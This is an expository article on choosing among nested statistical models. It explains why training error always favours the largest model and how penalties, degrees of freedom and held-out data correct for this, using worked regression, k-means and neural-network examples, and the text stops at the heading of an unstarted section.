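# Choosing among nested models by training error: why the largest model always wins, and how penalties and held-out data correct for it

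## Risk, training error and nested models

Model selection means using data to choose how large a set of candidate explanations to fit. To predict house prices, one might fit a straight line in floor area, a parabola, or a parabola with an extra term for the building's age. Each of these is a set of formulas, and fitting picks one formula from the set. Very often the sets are nested, as when the parabolas include every straight line because the squared term can have coefficient zero. The larger set then fits the observed houses at least as well as the smaller one, so choosing by fit alone leads to the largest set, however badly it predicts the price of the next house. Statisticians have worked on corrections since the early 1970s. Some add a penalty for size to the measure of fit, and others test each fitted formula on data not used in the fitting.

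### Data, loss and risk

The data are n observations z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution P. In a prediction problem, each observation is a pair (x, y), where x holds the features of a case, such as a house's floor area and age, and y is the response, such as its price. A predictor f is a function that turns x into a guess at y. In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) lists three main learning problems: sorting cases into classes, predicting a number, and estimating a probability density. Density estimation has no response, and the candidate f is itself a density for z.

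A loss ℓ(f; z) is a number that measures how badly f does on the observation z. Each of the three problems has a standard loss.

| Loss | Formula | Problem | Candidate with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (y − f(x))² | predicting a number | the mean of y at each x |
| 0-1 | 1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0 | classification | the more probable class at each x |
| Log | −ln f(z) | density estimation | the true density |

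The risk of f is its expected loss on a new observation from the same source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f; z)]

Under 0-1 loss the risk is the probability of a wrong classification. Under squared loss it includes the scatter of y around its mean given x, so even the best possible predictor f₀ has positive risk when the responses are noisy. A statistician can hope to reduce only the excess risk, the amount by which R(f) exceeds R(f₀). Under squared loss the excess risk is the average squared distance between f(x) and f₀(x). Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, conclude that predicting y well and estimating f₀ well are then the same task. Under log loss the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

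Nobody can compute the risk, because it depends on P. The observations do allow an average over the cases in hand, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f; z₁) + … + ℓ(f; zₙ)]

The training error of a predictor f fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of its risk R(f). The estimate can be biased when we use the same observations to choose f.

A model M is a set of candidate predictors or densities. An empirical risk minimiser f̂ is a member of M with the lowest empirical risk, and its empirical risk, R̂(f̂), is the training error of M. Machine-learning papers often use "model" for a single fitted function, as Brown and Ali (2024) do in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. Statisticians mostly mean the set, and one model can contain another only in that sense. Brown and Ali also point out that a model may have several empirical risk minimisers. These have the same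 training error but can differ in risk. Least squares has only one minimiser when there are fewer coefficients than observations and no redundant regressors.

### Maximum likelihood as a case of the same method

Much of classical statistics fits models by maximum likelihood, which looks at first like a different procedure. The likelihood of a density f is the probability density it assigns to the whole sample, and for independent observations that is the product f(z₁) × … × f(zₙ). Maximum likelihood picks the f in the model for which the product is largest. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the same f also has the largest sum ln f(z₁) + … + ln f(zₙ). Divide the sum by n, which changes nothing about the ranking, and reverse the sign, which turns the largest value into the smallest:

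(1/n) × [−ln f(z₁) − … − ln f(zₙ)]

This is the empirical risk under log loss, so the maximum likelihood estimate minimises it. The training error is then the maximised log-likelihood divided by −n.

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten throws. For a model that contains every probability of heads p between 0 and 1, the empirical log loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, which gives a training error of about 0.611. A model that contains only the fair coin has no parameter to fit, and its training error is ln 2, about 0.693.

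Least squares is, by definition, empirical risk minimisation under squared loss. It is also maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², because the negative log-density of y is then (y − f(x))²/(2σ²) plus a constant that does not involve f. Vapnik concludes that any theorem about empirical risk minimisation applies to both least squares and maximum likelihood.

### Nested families

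*Model Sorting* (Hajiani and Seyfe, 2024) defines a model M₁ as nested in M₂ if for every parameter value in M₁ there is some parameter value in M₂ that yields the same function. The two parameter values need not be equal. For example, the line a + bx belongs to the set of quadratics written as c₀ + c₁(x − 1) + c₂(x − 1)², with c₀ = a + b, c₁ = b and c₂ = 0. A nested family is a sequence of models M₁, M₂, …, each nested in the next.

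The single fair coin is nested in the set of all coins. Three families turn up much more often in practice:

- Polynomials by degree. Every polynomial of degree at most d is also one of degree at most d + 1, with a leading coefficient of zero.
- Regressions that add one variable at a time, in an order fixed beforehand. Setting the newest variable's coefficient to zero gives back the previous regression.
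- Autoregressions by order. An autoregression of order p predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of its last p values, and a zero weight on the oldest value reduces order p + 1 to order p. Successive values of a series depend on one another, so the assumption of independent observations fails here. Nesting is a relation between sets of functions, though, and holds regardless.

In these families each step adds a parameter, but a nested family can also grow without new parameters. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik limits the overall size of the weights in a neural network of fixed architecture. Raising the limit gives a larger set of functions with the same number of weights. Arlot and Celisse similarly describe choosing how strongly ridge regression or the lasso shrinks regression coefficients as choosing a model from a family.

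Not all pairs of models are nested. Regressions on age and floor area and regressions on age and location share the functions that use age alone, but each set also has functions that the other lacks. Hajiani and Seyfe call such models partially nested, although their definition, taken literally, requires only one shared function and so includes nested pairs too. Two models are non-nested if they share no function, as with the normal and Laplace distributions, since Laplace densities have a sharp peak that no normal density has. *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) gives tests of whether two models are equally close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it treats these situations as separate cases.

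Taking unions turns any list of models into a nested family. Hajiani and Seyfe start with the first model, then take the union of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The resulting family depends on the order of the list, and a union can be an awkward model. For example, the union of the regressions on age alone and the regressions on location alone contains no regression that uses both.

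### Approximation error and estimation error

Two separate things can go wrong when a statistician fits a model M. The set may contain no good predictor, or it may contain one that the data fail to single out. Write f̄ for the predictor in M with the lowest risk. The excess risk of the fitted predictor then splits exactly in two:

R(f̂) − R(f₀) = [R(f̄) − R(f₀)] + [R(f̂) − R(f̄)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra risk from looking only inside M. It depends on the model and the source of the data, but not on the sample. The second is the estimation error, the extra risk from having to find f̄ from n noisy observations, and it changes from sample to sample. Brown and Ali trace this split to work by Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1974. The split holds for any loss. When a computer cannot find the exact minimiser of the empirical risk, as with large neural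 networks, there is a third term for the unfinished optimisation.

As the models in a nested family get larger, the approximation error can only fall or stay level, because each model's f̄ also belongs to the next model. Hajiani and Seyfe show that this error stops falling for good at the first model that contains the best predictor in the whole family.

Estimation error usually increases with model size. A larger set contains more predictors that happen to fit the sample, a problem Brown and Ali compare to testing many hypotheses on a small dataset. Arlot and Celisse report that, in several classical problems where the model is a linear space with D free coefficients, the expected estimation error is roughly proportional to D. It is about σ²D/n for least squares with noise variance σ², and about D/(2n) for density estimation by maximum likelihood. Doubling the sample size therefore halves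 the estimation error but leaves the approximation error unchanged, which is why a larger sample can justify a larger model. Arlot and Celisse give the set of all continuous functions on an interval as an extreme example. It can approximate nearly anything, but the fitted function can pass through every data point, including the noise.

Textbooks often call this trade-off "bias and variance". The two splits agree in ordinary least squares, but Brown and Ali prove that they differ in general. Bias measures how far the average of the fitted predictors, taken over all the samples one might have drawn, is from the best possible predictor. That average can lie outside the model. Suppose the model contains the functions with a single jump. If one sample gives a jump at x = 1 and another gives a jump at x = 2, the average of the two fits has two jumps, and it may be closer to the truth than any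 function with one. In Brown and Ali's experiment with regression trees, which predict by a series of yes-or-no splits on x, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six splits while the approximation error was still positive, so zero bias does not prove that a model is large enough.

### The selection problem and the oracle

Given a family of models M₁, M₂, …, with fitted predictors f̂₁, f̂₂, …, the selection problem is to choose, using only the data, the model whose fitted predictor has the lowest risk. If the aim were instead to choose a model that contains the best predictor, the largest model in a nested family would always be a correct choice.

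Arlot and Celisse attribute the main difficulty to using the same data both to fit each model and to choose among them. Training error is the wrong criterion for this choice because it never rises as the models in a nested family grow. Nowak (2009), in *Introduction to Complexity Regularization*, adds that the empirical risk alone gives no easy way to tell whether a model is too small or too large.

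The oracle is the model in the family whose predictor, when fitted to the sample at hand, has the lowest risk. Identifying it requires knowing P, so it serves only as a benchmark. A typical theorem about a selection rule is an oracle inequality, which bounds the excess risk of the chosen predictor by a constant times the oracle's excess risk, plus a small remainder. A constant closer to one gives a stronger guarantee.

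The oracle can differ from the true model, which is the smallest model in the family that contains f₀. Any finite family has an oracle, but it has a true model only if at least one candidate contains f₀. Even then, the oracle for a particular sample can be smaller than the true model.

### A running example

A regression with known ingredients makes all of this concrete. The set-up follows Arlot (2019), in *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics*, where the points x₁, …, xₙ are fixed and only the responses are random. There are n = 100 responses, and each is the sum of a fixed signal and independent noise with mean zero and variance 1:

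yᵢ = Fᵢ + εᵢ

Here, a new observation is a fresh response at one of the same 100 points. The risk of a fitted predictor is therefore the noise variance of that response, which is 1, plus the average squared distance between the fitted values and the signal.

The candidate regressors are columns of 100 numbers, and they are orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two columns add up to zero. Adding a regressor therefore leaves the estimated coefficients of the others unchanged. The regressors enter in an order fixed before anyone sees the responses. Model k consists of all weighted sums of the first k regressors, and model 0 predicts zero everywhere. The models are nested, since each contains all the smaller ones.

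The squared signal components are 64, 25, 9 and 1.5 for the first four regressors and zero for the rest. Each is the part of the signal's total sum of squares that lies along that regressor. They sum to 99.5, or just under 1 per observation, so signal and noise contribute about equally to the variation in the responses. If every regressor has an average square of 1, the true coefficients are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and about 0.12.

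The noise also has a component along each regressor, and the square of that component is 1 on average, whether or not the regressor matters. Compared with this, 64 is unmistakable and 9 is still clear. The fourth regressor has a real effect, but at 1.5 it is barely larger than the average contribution from noise. The fifth and later regressors have no real effect, so they fit only noise.

Model 4 is the true model, but it is not the oracle in every sample. When the squared noise component along the fourth regressor exceeds 1.5, the estimated coefficient is further from the true value than zero is, so the oracle omits that regressor. A statistician with only the 100 responses cannot tell whether this has happened.

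## Why a larger nested model never fits the training data worse

The statistician in the running example cannot identify the oracle but can compute the training error of every model. In a nested family these errors never rise as the models grow. Suppose M₂ contains M₁, and let f̂₁ be an empirical risk minimiser in M₁. Since f̂₁ also belongs to M₂, the lowest empirical risk in M₂ cannot exceed R̂(f̂₁):

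min over M₂ of R̂(f) ≤ R̂(f̂₁) = min over M₁ of R̂(f)

Hajiani and Seyfe give this proof in terms of parameters and apply it to the whole family of nested models. If no predictor in a model attains a minimum training error, the same argument works with the greatest lower bound.

Besides nesting, the proof requires only that both fits use the same observations and the same loss, and that each minimizes that loss exactly. It makes no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds for any sample size, even if the observations depend on one another or every model in the family is false.

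Now let M_L be the largest model in the family. It contains every predictor in the other models, so

min(training error of M₁, …, training error of M_L) = training error of M_L

Someone who fits ten nested models and keeps the one with the lowest training error will therefore end up with the largest, unless a smaller model ties with it. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) makes the same point about maximum likelihood, which "invariably leads to choosing the highest possible dimension". Its examples are choosing the degree of a polynomial and the order of a Markov chain, which is the number of past states on which the next state depends.

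### Polynomials through four points

We fit polynomials of degree 0 to 3 by least squares to four observations, with x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and y = 0, 1, 1, 3. The residual sum of squares is the sum of the squared differences between the responses and the fitted values. It equals n times the training error, where n is the number of observations.

| Degree | Fitted polynomial | Residual sum of squares | Prediction at x = 4 |
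|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.1 + 0.9x | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 + 0.15x + 0.25x² | 0.45 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 2.5x − 2x² + 0.5x³ | 0 | 10 |

The constant fit is the mean, 1.25, which leaves a residual sum of squares of 4.75. Each higher degree adds one pattern of fitted values, orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Adding a pattern lowers the residual sum of squares by the square of the pattern's dot product with the responses, divided by the pattern's own sum of squares. The straight line adds −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, which is x minus its mean, and lowers the residual sum of squares by 4.5²/5 = 4.05. The parabola adds 1, −1, −1, 1 and lowers it by 1²/4 = 0.25. The cubic adds −1, 3, −3, 1 and lowers it by 3²/20 = 0.45, to zero.

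Training error ranks the cubic first, and so does R², the share of variation that a regression accounts for. R² rises from 0 to 0.85, 0.91 and 1 as the models grow. Neither measure uses a response at x = 4, where the four predictions range from 1.25 to 10. The cubic passes through equal responses at x = 1 and x = 2, then climbs, with a slope of 4 at the last point, compared with 0.9 for the line.

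The ranking follows from nesting, not from the number of parameters. A line through the origin has one parameter and leaves a residual sum of squares of 0.71 on these points. A model with one mean for even x and another for odd x has two parameters but fits worse, with a residual sum of squares of 2.5. Neither model contains the other, so the proof does not apply to them.

### Strict falls and ties

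In least squares, a new regressor can reduce the error only through the part of it that the existing regressors can't reproduce. The sum of squared errors falls by the square of the responses' component along that part. When the noise has a continuous distribution, this component is nonzero with probability one, so each regressor that isn't redundant lowers the training error until the fit is exact. After that, the error stays at zero for every larger model.

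When responses are rounded, the training errors of nested models can tie earlier. If the last response in the example were 2 instead of 3, the parabola's pattern would give 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0, so the best parabola would be the same as the best straight line.

A regressor with no real effect also lowers the training error. In the formula Arlot derives for the expected training error, each such regressor reduces the error by σ²/n, because the fit matches the part of the noise that lines up with it. In the running example, this reduction is 0.01 for each regressor from the fifth onwards.

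Under 0-1 loss, nested models often tie on training error. The training error is the number of mistakes divided by n, so it can take only n + 1 values and can fall at most n times, however many models the family has. In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues studied a family in which model d contains the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between two labels at most d times. Fitting one wrong label in the middle of a run of correct ones takes two switches, so allowing one extra switch often leaves the training error unchanged.

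Their data came from 100 segments of equal width with alternating labels, and 20% of the labels were flipped at random. Two neighbouring points therefore have different labels with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if they are in the same segment, and 0.68 if they are on either side of a boundary. A sample of 2000 points has about 0.32 × 2000 + 0.36 × 100 = 676 label changes, and a function needs that many switches to reach zero training error. The risk of the fitted function was lowest near 100 switches, so choosing by training error would have selected a model with more than six times too many.

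### The lowest risk in each model

The lowest risk available in a model is its approximation error plus a constant, so it too never rises along a nested family. Its later course is different from that of the training error, however. Let K be the position of the first model that contains the best predictor in the whole family. Every later model also contains that predictor and cannot improve on it, while every earlier model lacks it and has a higher minimum. Hajiani and Seyfe combine these facts into one chain, where Rₖ is the lowest risk in model k:

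R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ … ≥ R_{K−1} > R_K = … = R_L

In the running example, the lowest risks for models 0 to 4 are 1.995, 1.355, 1.105, 1.015 and 1, and the lowest risk stays at 1 for all later models. But the training error keeps falling past model 4. Hajiani and Seyfe base a selection test on this difference.

The lowest risk can also stay the same from one model to the next before K. If the third regressor had no effect and the fourth did, the lowest risk would be the same for models 2 and 3 and then fall again at model 4, so a single tie does not prove that K has been reached. An infinite family may have no K. For example, polynomials of increasing degree can approximate an exponential curve ever more closely but never equal it, so the lowest risk can fall at every degree.

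A larger model thus never lacks a good predictor that a smaller one has. As Kearns and colleagues put it, the difficulty is to realise this potential from a small sample. The four points show how large that difficulty can be. Suppose that the true relation is a straight line and that each response carries independent noise with variance σ². The set of cubics contains the true line, so its best member is as good as the best straight line. But the fitted cubic's prediction at x = 4 is

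4y₄ − 6y₃ + 4y₂ − y₁

where y₁ to y₄ are the four responses in order. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives a variance of 69σ². The fitted line predicts y₄ + 0.5y₃ − 0.5y₁, with a variance of 1.5σ². Both predictions are right on average, but the cubic's has 46 times the variance.

Marco Taboga describes the cause in StatLect's *Overfitting*. The empirical risk of any predictor splits into two terms:

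R̂(f) = R(f) + [R̂(f) − R(f)]

Minimising the left-hand side favours predictors with low risk, which is the aim, but it also favours predictors with a very negative bracket, whose error on this sample happens to be far below their risk. A larger model has more candidates of both kinds. Taboga adds that there is no general way to tell how much the bracket contributes to the minimum.

### Limits and penalties on the size of coefficients

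The proof also covers nested families that grow without new parameters, such as the straight lines whose slope is at most s in absolute value, with no limit on the intercept. Raising s gives a larger set. On the four points, the residual sum of squares is

0.70 + 5(0.9 − s)² for s up to 0.9

and 0.70 for any larger s. At s = 0 the model is the constant, with 4.75, and at s = 0.5 the sum is 1.5. Choosing s by training error leads to a limit of 0.9 or more, which is the same as having no limit.

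Ridge regression usually penalises the size of the coefficients instead of limiting it. It minimises the residual sum of squares plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, for a chosen λ ≥ 0. Kaufman and Rosset (2018), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom*, point out that this does not fit the plain definition of nesting. Changing λ changes the quantity to minimise but not the set of candidates. For a given training set, though, each λ gives the same fit as some limit s on the sum of squared coefficients. A larger λ matches a smaller s, so the fits behave as if they came from nested sets, although the match between λ and s depends on the data.

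A short argument shows that the training error cannot fall as λ rises. Let a be the fit at λ and b the fit at a larger value λ′, and write T for the residual sum of squares and P for the sum of squared coefficients. Each fit is the best for its own objective:

T(a) + λP(a) ≤ T(b) + λP(b)

T(b) + λ′P(b) ≤ T(a) + λ′P(a)

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(P(b) − P(a)) ≤ 0, so P(b) is at most P(a). The first inequality then gives T(a) ≤ T(b). Choosing λ by training error therefore leads to λ = 0, which removes the penalty.

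Adding variables while λ stays fixed can raise the training error. The proof covers only the quantity the fit minimises, which under a penalty is the training error plus the penalty term. Take two observations with responses 5 and 1, no intercept and λ = 1. One regressor has the values 2 and 0. Ridge regression gives it the coefficient 2, with residuals 1 and 1, so the residual sum of squares is 2 and the penalised total is 2 + 4 = 6. Now add a second regressor with the values 2 and −1. The coefficients become 12/7 and 5/14. The penalised total, which cannot rise, falls to about 5.64, but the residual sum of squares rises to about 2.58.

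Even without a penalty, a larger model can have higher training error if a statistician fits by one loss and compares by another. In the polynomial example, the least-squares line misses one of the four points by more than 0.4, and the parabola misses two by more than that. The problem comes up in everyday use of logistic regression, because the fit minimises log loss but users often compare models by the share of cases misclassified. Adding a variable can raise that share.

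### Fits that stop short of the minimum

Kearns and colleagues had a fast algorithm for finding the exact minimum of the training error for their switching functions, and they call this rare. Many models have no such algorithm, so the user gets whatever predictor a search procedure finds.

K-means clustering is an example small enough to work by hand. It places k centres among the data to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. An extra centre can always sit on top of an existing one, so the models are nested in k. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) notes that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general for more than one centre, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The standard method alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points, and it stops when nothing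 changes.

For the points 0, 4, 10 and 14, the best two centres are 2 and 12, with a sum of squared distances of 16. If k-means starts with three centres at 0, 7 and 14, it assigns both 4 and 10 to the centre at 7. That is already their mean, so the method stops at once with a sum of 18. This is a worse fit than the best two centres give, although the best three centres reach a sum of 8.

A simple protection is to start the larger fit from the smaller one's solution. Starting with centres at 2, 12 and 14, the method moves them to 2, 10 and 14, with a sum of 8. Neither of its steps can increase the sum, so from that start it can never end above the smaller fit's sum of 16.

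Real studies run into the same problem. *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025) fitted latent class models, which assign each survey respondent to one of k unobserved groups, by maximum likelihood from many random starting points. With four to seven classes, fewer than half of the runs reproduced the best likelihood found. The study raised the number of starts to 2000, with 500 carried through to the end, to improve the chance of reaching the true maximum. If a model with more classes had ended with a lower likelihood than the model before it, the search must have missed the larger model's maximum.

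Deep neural networks are the best-known case of a larger model fitting the training data worse in practice. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, at different depths. A deeper network can copy a shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, so its lowest possible training error cannot be higher. Yet on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training, and training for three times as many iterations did not remove the gap. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, a 56-layer network also had a higher training error than a 20-layer one.

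He and colleagues then introduced shortcut connections, which add the input of each pair of layers to its output, so a pair whose weights are all zero passes its input through unchanged. The shortcuts added no parameters but fixed the optimisation problem, and the 34-layer network now had a lower training error than the 18-layer one. A 1202-layer network had a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10. A 110-layer network had a similar training error but a lower test error, 6.43% against 7.93%, a difference that He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

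It is less clear why plain networks fail in this way. He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because they had checked that the gradients, the signals that steer training, kept a healthy size through the layers. They guessed that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) tentatively attributes the failure to too much depth relative to width, which pushes networks towards chaotic behaviour. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still gives vanishing or exploding gradients as the reason. All three explanations treat the failure as a problem of optimisation.

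Stopping every fit after a fixed amount of training also breaks the premise, because the models are then compared before they reach their minima. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports results for simplified networks trained for 200 passes through the data. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the average training risk from 0.13 to 0.46 in networks without shortcut connections. In networks with them, it rose from 0.055 to 0.083, so the shortcuts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

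### Models fitted to different data

Missing values can change the data from one model to the next without the analyst noticing, because many programs drop any case that lacks a value for a variable in the current model. Suppose that six houses have prices, measured from a baseline, of 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2. The first two have no garden, the next two have one, and the records don't cover the last two. The constant model uses all six houses and has a training error of 10/6, or about 1.67. Adding the garden variable leaves four houses and a training error of 9/4 = 2.25, so the larger model seems to fit worse. On those same four houses the constant model's training error is 2.5, so the larger model fits better, as the proof requires.

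Comparing sums instead of averages biases the comparison in the other direction. Dropping a case never raises the smallest possible residual sum of squares, so a variable with many missing values can look like an excellent predictor because those missing values exclude cases that were hard to fit.

R's `step` function searches for a better regression by adding or removing variables one at a time. R Documentation's *Choose a model by AIC in a Stepwise Algorithm* warns that all the models must use the same dataset, and `step` stops with an error if the number of observations changes. Ehlers, in *Error of Stepwise Regression with number of rows in use has changed*, explained that this is common because the set of complete cases varies with the variables in the model. The documentation advises removing the missing values first. Every model then uses the same cases, so the proof that a larger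 nested model never fits worse applies again, but the analyst loses the data recorded in the incomplete cases.

The same problem can arise in time series even when no values are missing. An autoregression of order p needs p earlier values for each prediction, so a series of 100 values gives 99 predictions to score at order 1 but only 95 at order 5. To compare the two orders fairly, one must fit and score both on the same 95 predictions.

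## How far training error understates error on new data

Nesting guarantees that a larger model fits the training data at least as well, but it does not determine by how much. For least squares, an exact answer comes from comparing the average squared error of the same fit on the responses used in the fitting and on a fresh set of responses at the same inputs.

### Least squares with D coefficients

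As in the running example, the signal values Fᵢ are fixed and the noise is independent with mean zero and variance σ². The model consists of all weighted sums of D non-redundant regressors, which the analyst picked without looking at the responses.

The n responses form a single point in n-dimensional space. We can rotate the axes so that the first D of them span the model. This rotation leaves sums of squares unchanged, and the noise still has variance σ² along every axis. In the new coordinates, the least-squares fit equals the response along the first D axes and is zero along the other n − D.

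| Axis | Training residual | Its expected square | Error on a new response | Its expected square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the D inside the model | 0 | 0 | new noise − old noise | 2σ² |
| One of the n − D outside | signal + old noise | signal² + σ² | signal + new noise | signal² + σ² |

Adding up the axes and dividing by n gives both averages. The squared signal outside the model, divided by n, is the approximation error, so

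expected training error = approximation error + σ²(1 − D/n)

expected error on new responses = approximation error + σ²(1 + D/n)

Arlot obtains the same pair of formulas with projections. The difference between them, 2σ²D/n, is the optimism of the model.

The optimism, the gap between training error and error on new responses, has two equal parts. The best predictor in the model has a risk equal to the approximation error plus σ². The training error is σ²D/n lower than this because the model has fitted some of the noise in the training responses. The error on new responses is higher by the same amount, the estimation error, because that noise is unrelated to the new responses.

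The derivation doesn't require the noise to be normal or the model to contain the true signal. A badly wrong model has the same optimism as a correct one with the same number of coefficients.

### The expected errors in the running example

With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the training error summed over the 100 observations is the squared signal the model leaves out plus 100 − D, and the new-data sum is the same squared signal plus 100 + D.

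| D | Squared signal left out | Expected training sum | Expected new-data sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 199.5 | 199.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.5 | 134.5 | 136.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 108.5 | 112.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 104.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 96 | 104 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 95 | 105 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The new-data sum is lowest at D = 4. The fourth regressor captures 1.5 units of signal and adds 1 unit of estimation error, so it lowers the new-data sum by only 0.5. Each regressor after the fourth lowers the training sum by 1 and raises the new-data sum by 1. With all 100 regressors, the fitted values equal the observed responses, and the predictions are about as bad as predicting zero everywhere.

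These figures are averages, and a single sample can be far from them. If the noise is normal, the training sum of model 4 has a standard deviation of about 14, which is larger than its gap of 8. But most of that variation is common to all the models because they share the 100 noise values. The drop from model 4 to model 10 has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 3.5.

Carnegie Mellon's *Evaluating Predictive Models* (2009) fits polynomials of degree 0 to 9 to one sample of twenty points whose x and y are independent normal random numbers, so the true curve is flat. Training error fell as the degree rose, while error on 200 new points rose so steeply that the notes plot it on a logarithmic scale. Part of that rise came from new points outside the range of the original x values, where high-degree polynomials take extreme values, but error also rose with degree on the new points inside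 that range.

### Efron's formula and degrees of freedom

Counting coefficients works for least squares with a fixed list of regressors. Bradley Efron found an expression in the 1980s that covers any fitting rule under squared loss. Let f̂ᵢ be the fitted value for observation i, and let yᵢ* be a new response at the same input, independent of the sample. Expand the two squares. The terms E(yᵢ²) and E(yᵢ*²) are equal and cancel, and so do the two copies of E(f̂ᵢ²). That leaves the cross terms:

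E(yᵢ* − f̂ᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² = 2E(yᵢf̂ᵢ) − 2E(yᵢ*)E(f̂ᵢ) = 2 Cov(yᵢ, f̂ᵢ)

The last step uses the fact that yᵢ* and yᵢ have the same mean. Averaging over the observations gives

optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, f̂₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, f̂ₙ)]

The more each response pulls its own fitted value towards itself, the more the training error understates error on new data. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the formula for this gap makes no assumption about the fitting rule, so it applies to a regression tree or a neural network as much as to a straight line.

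The degrees of freedom of a fitting rule are the sum of the covariances between each response and its fitted value, divided by the noise variance σ². The optimism is 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom, and for least squares with D coefficients the degrees of freedom are exactly D. Patil and colleagues also define degrees of freedom from optimism, so that a rule has d degrees of freedom if its optimism matches that of least squares on d regressors.

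In the four-point polynomial example, raising the response at x = 3 by 1 raises the fitted straight line there by 0.7. The same change at x = 2 raises the line there by 0.3, and by symmetry the values are 0.3 at x = 1 and 0.7 at x = 0. The sum is 2, the number of coefficients in a line. For the constant fit, each response moves its own fitted value by 0.25, so the sum is 1. The cubic passes through every point, so each response moves its fitted value by the full amount and the sum is 4. Any rule that reproduces the training responses exactly likewise has n degrees of freedom, whatever it predicts between the points. This seriously limits degrees of freedom as a measure when the new data come with new inputs.

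The degrees of freedom need not be a whole number. For ridge regression, Kaufman and Rosset give them as the sum of d²/(d² + λ). When the regressors are orthogonal, the sum has one term for each regressor, and d² is the sum of squares of that regressor's column. In the running example, each column has a sum of squares of 100 if its average square is 1. With λ = 100, each regressor then counts as half a degree of freedom, and ten regressors count as five.

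### What a useless coefficient gains

Suppose the noise is normal and the next regressor has no real effect. Adding it lowers the residual sum of squares by σ² times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. This variable has a mean of 1 and a median of about 0.45, and it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. Adding the regressor also raises the squared distance between the fitted values and the signal by exactly the same amount. In any given sample, the useless regressor that most improves the training fit therefore also moves the fitted values furthest from the signal.

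Adding a regressor with a real effect lowers the training residual sum of squares by its squared signal component plus σ² on average, and lowers the new-data sum by the squared component minus σ². The fourth regressor of the running example lowers the training sum by 2.5 but the new-data sum by only 0.5. A regressor leaves the expected new-data sum unchanged when its squared component equals σ², and the expected drop in the training sum is then 2σ². A penalty of 2σ² per coefficient would cancel the training sum's optimism.

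A similar result holds for maximum likelihood in large samples. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, if the smaller model is true, twice the gain in maximised log-likelihood from one extra parameter has approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The theorem requires a smooth likelihood and a true parameter value that isn't on the edge of the allowed range. Since this distribution has a mean of 1, one unneeded parameter lowers the training error under log loss by about 1/(2n) on average.

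For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten throws, letting the probability of heads vary lowered the training error from 0.693 to 0.611. Multiplying the drop by 2n = 20 gives 1.65. By the chi-square approximation, a fair coin would produce a gain at least that large about 20% of the time. Counting the outcomes directly gives 34%, so ten throws are too few for the approximation to be accurate. Either way, the gain is little evidence that the coin is biased.

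### Choosing the best of many

All of this assumes that the analyst fixed the order of the regressors beforehand. Often the analyst instead adds whichever candidate from a pool improves the fit most. With 50 orthogonal noise regressors, the drop in the residual sum of squares from adding the best one is proportional to the largest of 50 independent chi-square values. The median of this largest value is about 6.1, the point that a single chi-square value stays below with probability 0.5^(1/50), or 98.6%. Its mean is about 6.5, compared with 1 for a single noise regressor chosen in advance.

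The search also uses this same 6.5 degrees of freedom to add one coefficient. In the running example, adding the best of 50 useless regressors to the four real ones lowers the expected training sum from 96 to about 89.5 and raises the expected new-data sum from 104 to about 110.5. The gap is about 21, whereas counting five coefficients would have predicted 10.

Ordinary significance tests go wrong for the same reason. Each noise regressor has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 92%.

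Best subset selection, the general version of this problem, fits every set of k regressors and keeps the one with the lowest training error. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) examines how many effective parameters the search adds. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) notes that a subset fixed before seeing the data uses exactly k degrees of freedom, and that choosing the best subset uses more than k. A nested family with a fixed order has only one candidate of each size, so it avoids these extra degrees of freedom at each size.

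### Freedman's simulation

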